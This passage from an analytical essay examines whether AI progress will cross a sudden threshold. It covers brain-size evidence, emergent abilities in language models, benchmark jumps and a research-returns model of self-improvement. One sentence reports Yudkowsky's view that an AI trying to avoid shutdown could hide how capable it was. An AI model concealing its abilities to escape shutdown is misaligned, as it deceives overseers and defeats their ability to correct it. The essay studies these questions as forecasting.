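6. If evolution met a threshold, AI probably can too.

A threshold of general intelligence is one possible explanation of the facts about brains and achievements, and it should be weighed against others. Applying it to AI also assumes that what held for brains also holds for machines that people design.

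Yudkowsky was more cautious in 2008, when he debated the subject with Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their blog posts and a transcript of a live rematch in 2011. In his posts, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap only "lightly suggests" a threshold, as when adding the last gear makes a machine far more powerful. He was tentative for two reasons. The two lines separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to evolve, so the gap could be the sum of a long series of changes. The evolutionary evidence also might not apply at all to AI that programmers build.

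He also saw that no gear can literally have been missing, because every ancestor had a working brain. Anyone who claims that a few final changes made the difference has to say what they were. One of his candidates was reflection, the brain's ability to model and control itself. Another was a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity. If motivation made the difference, apes already had much of the necessary brainpower and used it for other things, and AI developers shouldn't expect to see the same jump.

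Yudkowsky also cited the burst of sophisticated artefacts that accompanied modern humans in Europe a few tens of thousands of years ago as evidence of suddenness. This evidence was already doubtful, because the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued in 2000 that the same kinds of artefact appeared gradually in Africa over a much longer period.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warned against inferring much from brain size. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if an early hominid's brain had only needed to be four times larger, evolution would have produced humans much sooner. Most of the difference must therefore lie in how the brain works.

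He did conclude from the growth in size that extra neurons must still have been improving hominid thinking. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation makes the brain more efficient, evolution can shrink the brain to save energy, or keep the neurons and get more thinking out of them. Hominid brains grew, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. This growth is evidence against the view that every equal step in intelligence needs ten times the hardware. But it isn't evidence of a threshold, because steadily good returns could also produce a large gap.

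The 2025 version relies more on size. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as a larger, slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee brain. They suggest that AI might need only a model three or four times larger, or that it might need a new architecture and a decade of research. According to their endnote, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase within four years, or about five successive quadruplings. Developers have therefore repeated the chimpanzee-to-human increase in size several times, and only tests of the models can show whether any of those increases crossed a threshold.

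Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI is to one, because nobody knows what changed in human brains. They also say their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one could leave very little time to react.

### Counting the neurons

Neuroscience supports the claim that human and chimpanzee brains are alike. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale. Textbooks had treated it as exceptional, with 100 billion neurons and an oversized cortex. Her group had counted about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, as they would expect in any primate brain of that size. Among primates, the number of neurons rises in proportion to the brain's mass, so a chimpanzee's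 400-gram brain should contain roughly a quarter as many as ours. She made the same argument in a later paper, *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012).

Brain weight doesn't predict ability across all mammals. A cow's brain weighs about 400 grams, as does a chimpanzee's, and a capybara's weighs as much as a rhesus monkey's, but the animals in each pair have very different abilities. Comparing brains by weight therefore works only within a group of animals whose neurons are packed in the same way.

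In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the human brain was three times the size expected for a primate of our build, and that the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and abstract thought, was six times the expected size. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports a study led by Herculano-Houzel that found the prefrontal region had the same share of neurons and the same relative volume in humans as in other primates. Humans differed in the total number of neurons in the cortex, which Editage's *Total number of cortical neurons distinguishes the human brain* gives as 16 billion, against 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans. The prefrontal result is disputed, since in 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues measured a larger prefrontal share in humans.

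If Herculano-Houzel is right, the puzzle gets harder, because we have less than twice as many cortical neurons as some animals that have never built a fire. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) makes it harder still by pointing out that the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and that little came of it. Brain weight grew more than fivefold in that step, a larger increase than from chimpanzees to humans. The returns to a bigger brain therefore weren't constant. A threshold inside the brain could explain this, but so could a change in what individuals were able to learn from each other.

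### What chimpanzees can't inherit

Hanson's explanation was culture. In the 2011 debate, he argued that a mind is powerful mainly because of the many things it knows and knows how to do, and much less because of its architecture. Language let humans pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated in societies as well as in genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a feedback loop in which more know-how favoured people with bigger brains and better social learning, whose descendants could then accumulate more know-how.

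The best evidence for this view comes from the period after human brains had stopped growing. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they had no farms, writing or metal. Farming began only after the last ice age. Much of the difference between what chimpanzees and modern humans can do therefore arose with no obvious change in the brain.

If culture explains the gap between humans and apes, a language model is in a very different position from an ape, because it is trained on the written record of human culture. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues from this against the prediction that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun the process that trains it. Evolution could pass on only what fitted into genes, so almost everything an animal learned died with it. Culture gave humans a one-time gain by removing that bottleneck,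 but AI training never had it, so Pope concludes that AI has no similar gain to make.

Yudkowsky answers that an ape can't use culture even when people offer it. He cited Kanzi, a bonobo he called a chimpanzee, who picked up human symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his mother. Kanzi learned an impressive amount but never became a scientist. Hanson replied that apes mostly lack the social instincts to cooperate, and that tame ones could do many jobs, even in laboratories. When Yudkowsky asked whether they could innovate, Hanson had no real answer. Yudkowsky compared an almost-human brain to a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't reach the person at all.

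I think Yudkowsky is right that absorbing culture takes a certain kind of brain.

But language models already seem to be past that threshold. His example of something chimpanzees would never understand, even in a million years, was linear algebra, which language models learn from text.

Yudkowsky's other answer is that more gains of this kind may lie ahead. He accepts that the ability to share knowledge may have been a one-time gain, but suggests that humans might be only 1% of the way across that threshold. People communicate slowly, in words. Minds that could copy whole skills to each other, or duplicate their best scientist a thousand times, would accumulate knowledge far more efficiently. He also gives the counterargument that going from no accumulation to 1% could matter more than going from 1% to 99%, but he is still very sceptical that such a young species has already crossed every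 important threshold.

That scepticism is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many more such things there are, which Hanson kept asking in 2011. Hanson thought an AI in somebody's basement would need a series of them to overtake the world, while Yudkowsky thought one or two would do. Hanson did accept one sharp threshold for machines. A computer simulation of a scanned human brain would be useless until it was almost entirely right, and would then work as well as the person.

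Culture itself may have started at a threshold. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, treats skills and ideas as things that reproduce by spreading from brain to brain. Let *R* be the average number of people who learn a skill from each person who has it. After twenty rounds of teaching, the number of people with the skill falls to 12% of its starting value if *R* is 0.9, but grows almost sevenfold if *R* is 1.1. The same arithmetic governs a nuclear chain reaction. A slightly better memory or a slightly larger group could push *R* past 1.

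On this account, Hanson's claim that culture produced the gap is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in brains triggered it. The account also weakens the argument that AI has already had its cultural gain. Language models inherit what people have discovered, but the human advantage came from each generation adding to what it inherited. The equivalent for AI would be systems that accumulate their own discoveries without much human help, and training on human text doesn't provide that.

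### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, considers the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. His reply, in a 2018 essay that Alexander quotes at length, is about what evolution was selecting for:

- Evolution selects for reproductive success. It wasn't trying to make chimpanzees good at technology, science or accumulating culture.
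- Some simple change might therefore have made them much better at those things, without evolution having any reason to make it.
- A process can improve steadily at what it selects for while other abilities change very abruptly.
- AI developers select for usefulness. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they will make it early, so usefulness should grow fairly smoothly.

Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A jump like this couldn't happen at a company that had cared about sales from the start.

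Christiano combines this with a general expectation that a worse version of a technology will come before a good one, because it is usually easier to build. A somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. He thinks history mostly fits this expectation, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that chimpanzees are nearly useless at engineering because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor practised. Evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, not for any of these subjects, yet the resulting brain could handle them. He concluded that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can open up a huge range of new subjects at once, whatever the process that produced it was optimizing for. He conceded that the curve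 should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming at generality, but objected that Christiano hadn't shown it would be smooth.

Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, which Ngo considered 50% likely. The second is that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. He considered this 30% likely, because he expected researchers to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction.

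His doubt about the first claim rests partly on work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If attempts to copy a skill succeed 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts about ten attempts on average, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. Because halving the error rate doubles the chain's length, culture could become valuable quite suddenly even if evolution had been selecting for it. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, as catching a fish is easier than building a house, so each would start to spread at a different time and the total value of culture would rise more smoothly.

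Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended Christiano in the comments. He gave the example of a physics student who learns abstract algebra unusually fast because he already knows so much mathematics from physics. A chart of the student's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because he had been working on something else. Shah thought Ngo's second claim was unnecessary. He argued that even clumsy developers should make fairly continuous progress if they keep judging their systems by usefulness, since the argument depends on what developers select for, not on how clever they are.

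Shah's version is stronger, but developers don't select directly for usefulness at every stage. Pretraining selects only for predicting text, so, like evolution, it can produce an ability abruptly, even while the loss falls smoothly. Developers then test the result, train it further for the jobs customers want, and abandon designs that don't help. Christiano's argument therefore applies well to the sequence of products companies release, but less well to a single large training run.

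### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano made his expectation of a slow takeoff testable. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading term. World output now doubles about every 25 years by Alexander's figure, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year. If a one-year doubling followed immediately, output would quadruple in five years, compared with fifty at today's pace. Even growth that reaches infinity in finite time can count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. On a hyperbola with *k* = 1, a four-year doubling ends four years before the singularity, and the first one-year doubling starts two years before it, so the four-year doubling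 finishes first. Ngo notes that Christiano's scenario is much faster than any mainstream view, so Christiano and Yudkowsky are closer to each other than either is to most economists. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether economic output has ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many, which is one definition of a fast takeoff. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably having never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. Both cases fall in the period when farming began and spread, and estimates of output that far back are very rough. The industrial revolution doesn't qualify. A fast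 takeoff would be rare by historical standards but may have precedents.

The test measures economic output, which can behave differently from the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI could count as a fast takeoff. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI produces 1% of world output and its contribution quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total output rises by 72% over the first three years, then more than doubles in the fourth. Output did not double over four years before it doubled in one, so the test classes the takeoff as fast, even though AI's contribution grew at a constant rate.

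Yudkowsky also expects little warning from output figures because regulators could keep useful systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, and an AI trying to avoid being shut down could hide how capable it was. Neither possibility requires a threshold in intelligence, so a fast takeoff by Christiano's test wouldn't prove that Yudkowsky was right about chimpanzees.

### How far one lineage can take the argument

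Human evolution shows that small steps can add up to an enormous difference in power, so a threshold in AI is possible. Comparing humans with chimpanzees is much less informative about how abrupt the change was, because living chimpanzees aren't our ancestors and the species in between are extinct. *Homo erectus* probably had some language and spread across much of Africa and Asia, but was never nearly as dominant as we are. If several such species had survived, the difference between chimpanzees and humans would look more gradual.

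Human evolution is a single case, and not a randomly chosen one. Yudkowsky points out that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. That makes it hard to infer from our own existence how easily evolution or people could produce general intelligence.

Human evolution also doesn't show where a threshold would be on a chart of AI progress. Alexander tries a conversion he calls very forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans come to about one year. But AI doesn't pass through the levels of animal intelligence in order. Language models could write essays and solve equations before they could reliably remember last week's work, a combination of abilities that no ape has had.

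This matters most for the claim that AI has yet to cross its threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since it had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that something might "click" once developers fix its weaknesses in long-term memory and continual learning. It might, but chimpanzees already remember for years and learn throughout their lives. They lack language and abstract thought, so we can't infer from their history what will happen when long-term memory is added to a system that already has both.

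## Sudden jumps in what trained models can do

Researchers can train the same kind of AI model at many sizes and test each one, which they can't do with the species that came between apes and humans. If intelligence has thresholds, some of them should show up as the models get larger. Prediction error falls smoothly with size, as the scaling laws describe, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

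### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart, scores stay close to random guessing up to some scale and then climb well above chance.

Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, scored almost zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any major change of design, but with 540 billion parameters, about three times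 as many as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues warned that these scales aren't fixed, since better training data can make an ability appear in a smaller model. They also noticed that the scoring could miss progress. On six of the tasks, small models got better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that problem into a general explanation of sudden jumps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

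| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | practically never |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per step improves steadily will therefore seem to learn a ten-step task quite suddenly, and a hundred-step task later and even more suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps depend on how answers are scored. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of asking whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also gave the models many more questions and found that even the small ones did better than chance when the whole answer had to be right. Such low accuracy is easy to miss on a short test. A model with 60% accuracy per step gets about 0.6% of ten-step answers right, so on a hundred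 questions it will more often than not score zero.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. When the team rescored LaMDA's answers by the probability it had given the right option, its jumps disappeared.

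The usual reply is that the strict score is the relevant one for people who use these models, because they also need the whole answer right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank transfer needs every digit to be correct. For these users, a rise from 3% to 60% turns a useless tool into a useful one, even if accuracy per step rose gradually. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the coding models of late 2025 had improved incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable.

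Both sides can be right, because they disagree mainly about what counts as a jump. The gradual improvement behind a jump matters most for forecasting, because anyone who can measure accuracy per step can estimate when a model will manage the whole task. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. If errors halve at regular intervals, the time horizon grows exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while the score on any task of fixed length stays near zero and then rises sharply.

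### When the network itself changes

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. One of the clearest exceptions is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on part of a table of sums in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit. A network soon memorises the sums it was trained on but fails on the rest. If training continues long enough, it suddenly starts getting almost all the unseen sums right.

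Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed the inner workings of one of these networks in 2023. It had gradually learned a general method based on sines and cosines while its score on unseen sums was still poor. The score jumped only as the memorised answers faded. So a smooth measure of progress existed even here, but the researchers could construct it only because they had worked out which method the network was learning.

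The best-studied case in language models is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after reading an unfamiliar full name, the model can supply the surname when the first name comes up again. Induction needs two attention heads, which are parts of the network that look back at earlier tokens. One head records which token came before each token. The other uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

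Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how such abilities form in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. On a simple repetition task, the probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. When the team imposed the attention patterns from the copy after the jump on the copy before it, the earlier copy recovered most of the improvement. This shows that the earlier copy mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

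The timing of the jump depended partly on chance. Baherwani and colleagues had ten versions of each model, which differed only in their random starting values. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but versions of the same size learned it at different times, and some of the smaller ones never did.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same kind of chance variation in finished models. They trained hundreds of small models on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any they had seen in training. The results clustered into successes and failures, even when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. This counts against the idea that better scoring always removes the jump. However, among models large enough to learn the task at all, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

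Suppose this share is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive sizes. The average score rises smoothly. But a company usually trains each of its largest models only once, so it might see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the third size is a threshold.

Some tasks require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve with too few layers, however its answers are scored. Reasoning models can get around some of these limits because writing out intermediate steps lets them pass the problem through the same layers many times.

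It is unclear how common such internal changes are. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) say in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that researchers have found evidence of an internal mechanism for only a few abilities, and haven't looked for one behind most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

### Abilities tied to a level of loss

Size is a poor guide to when an ability will appear, because a small model with more training can outperform a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and gave them twelve tests at intervals during training. Models with the same loss got similar scores, whatever their size.

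Scores improved from the beginning on eight of the tests, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were a collection of exam questions in English, another in Chinese, and a set of maths word problems in both languages. For the exams, the change also appeared under continuous scoring.

The 2.2 figure applies only to that training data and that way of splitting text into tokens, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's published losses on its own code. OpenAI links fluent conversation to GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning to GPT-4's 0.91, and major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics to losses below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they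 will be. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

That makes the list weak evidence for thresholds. OpenAI matched abilities to losses afterwards, using only a few models, and any ability that improved over those years would have lined up with some loss. Later training also matters, since GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4 at nearly the same loss. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses that OpenAI's post mentions, along with the unknown floor on loss. Close to that floor, even a very small fall in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

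Even without later training, loss is often a poor predictor of test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, stayed flat, fell, went up and down, or jumped suddenly. In one comparison, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the researchers measured loss on a different sample of text.

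### Forecasting a jump before it happens

Some jumps can be predicted from earlier changes inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that were identical except for their random starting values. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The attention head that records the previous token formed about 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the models formed this head almost exactly matched the order in which they learned induction. A rule based on the loss ranked the models equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way.

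Howe then set a rule that predicted a 300-step window for each jump before testing it on new models. The rule was right for all ten models with a wider design and for nine of the ten that learned a different artificial language.

He also tried to make the rule fail. He designed a language in which the first head is useful for another purpose, and trained ten models in conditions where they couldn't learn induction. The rule wrongly predicted a jump for all ten. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as the first head removed the false alarms.

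Unlike OpenAI's list, this is forecasting, but it works only for small models and for abilities whose parts somebody has already identified. No one knows which parts of a network have to form before it can find an original proof or design a good experiment, so researchers can't yet use the method to predict the abilities that matter most for takeoff.

### The 2026 record

During 2026, scores on several difficult tests rose from almost nothing to high levels in about a year or less.

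| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, November 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup and 70.3% without it, so nearly 30 points of the rise came from the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified the 100% score. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported the latest score on it, for Claude Fable 5.2.

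The Epoch Capabilities Index rose much less sharply, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 169 thirteen months later for GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 97.6% on FrontierMath. That 19-point gain was somewhat faster than the trend of about 14 points a year since late 2024. Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November.

Steady progress on the index can turn a nearly impossible test into a nearly solved one within a year. Under the index's formula, going from 5% to 97.6% over 19 points of ability implies a fairly steep test, on which a model needs only about 13 points to get from 10% to 90%. At 14 points a year, that takes 11 months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

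The Remote Labor Index shows a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% with an ECI only five points higher. By the same formula, that rise is no bigger a step in ability than a rise from 2.5% to 6.4%, which few people would have noticed.

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and the next model, Opus 5, scored 30.2%. If the test were as steep as FrontierMath Tier 4, that rise would require a gain of nearly ten points of ability, or eight months of progress at the usual rate. Opus 5 may have crossed a threshold in learning unfamiliar rules, but ARC-AGI-3 may also be a steeper test, or Anthropic may have trained the model on similar tasks.

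The most striking case is in mathematics. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when an upgraded model began answering long-standing questions one after another. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimization problems. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Yet METR noted that improvement on mathematics tests had hardly sped up.

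All-or-nothing scoring could explain much of this contrast, because one false step ruins a proof. If a proof takes 1,000 steps, a model with 99% accuracy per step will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, while one with 99.9% accuracy will succeed more than a third of the time. If a computer can check the proof, the model needs to succeed only once. With a success rate of one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. So when AI solves a famous problem depends partly on how many attempts somebody pays for.

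But accuracy per step doesn't measure the ability to come up with new ideas. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI's proof uses a completely new construction. Nobody has a continuous measure of the ability to invent such constructions, so we don't know whether it also improved gradually.

### How often other technologies jumped

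Evidence from other technologies gives a rough idea of how surprising a large jump in AI would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, so AI Impacts counts it as a 95-year discontinuity.

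AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress, spread across 20 of the trends. Many were in trends so irregular that it was unclear what should have happened next. Only 14 were both clear departures from the trend and worth at least a century of progress. Ten events caused those 14, which occurred in 12 of the trends, or 32%. That percentage is a loose upper bound for technology in general, since AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps.

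Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example of a sudden jump. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. There was no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition with AlexNet, the network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012.

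Some of the jumps came when steady progress reached a minimum requirement. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes improved in speed and range for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one crossed nonstop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks someone following the trends could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles.

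*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two main reasons for jumps. Some technologies, such as the atomic bomb, don't work at all until every part is in place. Others, such as powered flight, attract so little effort that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row. Lack of effort isn't a plausible reason in AI today, because several rich companies are working on similar systems. That leaves the possibility that general intelligence doesn't work until all its parts are present. This is the threshold claim itself, and we can't determine from the historical record whether it's true.

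The ten years of progress required for a discontinuity in AI Impacts' study is also a very demanding standard in a field as fast as AI. On METR's chart, at one doubling every seven months, a ten-year jump would be 17 doublings, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 65 working years. Claude Mythos Preview's five-month lead over Anthropic's old trend falls far short of ten years, and even a one-year jump, which could matter a great deal, would not count.

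### Many local thresholds or one general one

A local threshold changes one ability or a few closely related ones, while a general threshold would improve many unrelated abilities at about the same point. The abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued look local, since the training compute at which they first appeared varies by a factor of about 28,000. If one change had produced them all, they should have appeared much closer together. The shared loss of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found comes closest to a general threshold, but it involved only exams and maths problems, and performance on the other eight tests had been improving all along.

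Many local jumps can add up to a smooth curve. If a model acquires a thousand abilities, each overnight but at different times, no single jump changes the average by more than 0.1 percentage points. The ECI's fairly steady rise is therefore compatible with abrupt changes in individual abilities, and a sudden success on one test doesn't mean that general ability is about to jump. Genewein and colleagues accordingly think that a series of transformative changes may describe advanced AI better than a single step.

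A threshold in one ability can still have general effects if many other abilities depend on it. Induction is a small example, because a model can use it to pick up patterns in any kind of text. For takeoff, the most important ability of this kind is AI research, since a sudden improvement there could speed up progress in everything else.

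## When self-improvement would become self-sustaining

If progress in everything else depends on AI research, the most important threshold is the point at which AI's help with that research becomes self-sustaining. This threshold has a precise mathematical form, much like that of a nuclear chain reaction, whereas nobody can say exactly what a threshold of general intelligence would be.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or end up in atoms that don't split. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The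 stack couldn't sustain a reaction until they added the fifty-seventh layer, which raised *k* to about 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled roughly every two minutes.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has an equation for the corresponding process in AI:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance then stays constant, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. The doubling time shrinks if recalcitrance falls and lengthens if it rises. Bostrom gave no units for either quantity, so nobody can check the equation against data.

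### The research model

Economists have a more specific version, which they developed to explain how research produces growth. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can do with a fixed amount of hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give one way to measure it: the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let *E* be the research effort. Then

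growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*^λ / *S*^β

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 0.5, a team four times as large makes progress only twice as fast, because its members duplicate work and wait for one another. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team improves software at half the percentage rate once the software is four times better.

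As long as people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *E* is proportional to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the returns to research, or how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Those *r* doublings of software then produce *r* doublings of effort, so *r* has the same role as *k* in the reactor.

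The table compares three values of *r*, with β fixed at 0.5. Its unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.07 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Time until software is 8 times better | 3.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Time until it is about 1,000 times better | 14 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Time until it is about a million times better | 42 | 20 | 11 |
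| Time for infinitely many doublings | never | never | 15 |

The comparison with a reactor is misleading in one respect, because software keeps improving when *r* is below 1, though more and more slowly, whereas a chain reaction dies out when *k* is below 1. At *r* = 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times better.

Progress also looks much the same on either side of the threshold for a long time. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, an eightfold improvement takes about 14 months at *r* = 0.8 and 13 months at *r* = 1.2. A small change in *r* makes an enormous difference only after many doublings, so although *r* = 1 is an exact boundary in the mathematics, someone watching a company cross it might notice nothing for a year or more.

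### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software with past growth in research effort. If a field's effort doubles every two years while its software doubles every year, *r* is 2.

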